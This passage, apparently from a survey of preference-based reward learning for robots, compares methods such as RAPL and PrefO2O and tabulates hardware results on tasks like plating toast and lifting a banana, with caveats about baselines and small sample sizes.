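| Pick up a cup by its handle | 20% | 30% | 70% | 80% | 70% |
| Put a fork in a bowl | 20% | 10% | 40% | 50% | 70% |
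| Pick up chips without crushing them | 40% | 40% | 40% | 70% | 60% |

On average, 20 rankings with RAPL did as well as 100 used directly, although RAPL turned its 20 into twice as many rankings for training the policy. Needing fewer rankings matters because Tian and colleagues took about a day to collect 200 for one task. These results also reflect the purpose of this kind of learning better than most task-success figures do, because the original policy could already do the tasks and the user wanted them done differently.

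PrefO2O, the method that copies answers from earlier tasks, gives each robot its own small input network, which translates the robot's states and actions into a shared description. Wang and colleagues found that the direction separating preferred from rejected behaviour in this description tracked progress towards the object most closely and smoothness least. Preferences about completing the task may therefore transfer between robots more easily than preferences about style. The researchers don't say whether the policies they ran on a physical Kinova arm had learned from answers about another robot. The clearest evidence of transfer on a physical robot is still Robometer's success on the unfamiliar SO-101 arm.

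There is even less evidence about new camera positions. None of these studies changed only the camera position between learning a reward and using it. Robometer's test recordings presumably came from different cameras, but the robots and tasks differed too. A team could check its own reward model without extra rollouts by filming its existing ones from two angles as they run and seeing whether the scores rank them in the same order from both angles.

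### Results on hardware

The table collects physical tests from this and earlier sections. The rollout column counts only policy runs that the robot learned from, so it excludes demonstrations and final tests unless otherwise noted.

| Task and study | Who answered | Comparisons | Physical rollouts | Yardstick | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peel apples (Lin and colleagues) | One expert | None, scores instead | None, but 150 demonstrations | Score above 3 out of 9 | 60% before finetuning, 100% after (5 attempts each) |
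| Handle a cup, fork and bag of chips (Tian and colleagues) | The user | 20 rankings of three videos per task | Not reported | User's verdict | 27% good before, 67% after (15 attempts per task) |
| Fly loops (Merk and colleagues) | One person | 1,000 | None, trained in simulation | Completing the manoeuvre | Completed, number of flights not reported |
| Stack cubes, pick and place (Wang and colleagues) | People, on earlier tasks | 100 per earlier task, none on the new one | None, trained in simulation | Task success | 7 of 10 and 6 of 10 |
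| Reach and push (Hejna and Sadigh) | Script | 200 or 2,000 per goal, plus pretraining | None, trained in simulation | Distance from the goal | 5.6 to 18.8 cm, short of success on average |
| Walk in an exoskeleton (Tucker and colleagues, CoSpar) | Three users | Up to 19 each | 20 gaits each | User's blind ranking | All three ranked the gaits as predicted |
| Plate toast (Torne and colleagues) | People | 295 pairs, 1,477 labels | 128 | Task success | 70%, against 30% for filtered cloning (20 attempts each) |
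| Lift a banana, open a drawer (Luu and colleagues) | One person | 5 and 10 | None, but 40 to 50 recorded attempts per task | Task success | 8 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

The table can't show which method is best. Lifting a banana 80% of the time isn't necessarily a better result than plating toast 70% of the time, because the toast task is harder and the robots started from different data. The number of comparisons doesn't measure efficiency either. Five comparisons were enough for the banana task partly because it's easy to see whether the banana left the table, and the looping drone needed no physical rollouts only because it had a good simulator.

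The baselines also differ. Lin and colleagues measured the improvement over their own base policy, while Torne and colleagues compared their method with filtered cloning, which had already learned from successful rollouts. The small numbers of attempts add uncertainty. By Lin and colleagues' method for calculating error ranges, 8 successes in 10 attempts are consistent with a true success rate from 49% to 94%, and 5 in 10 with 24% to 76%. Even within the banana study, the improvement from 5 successes to 8 could therefore be luck.
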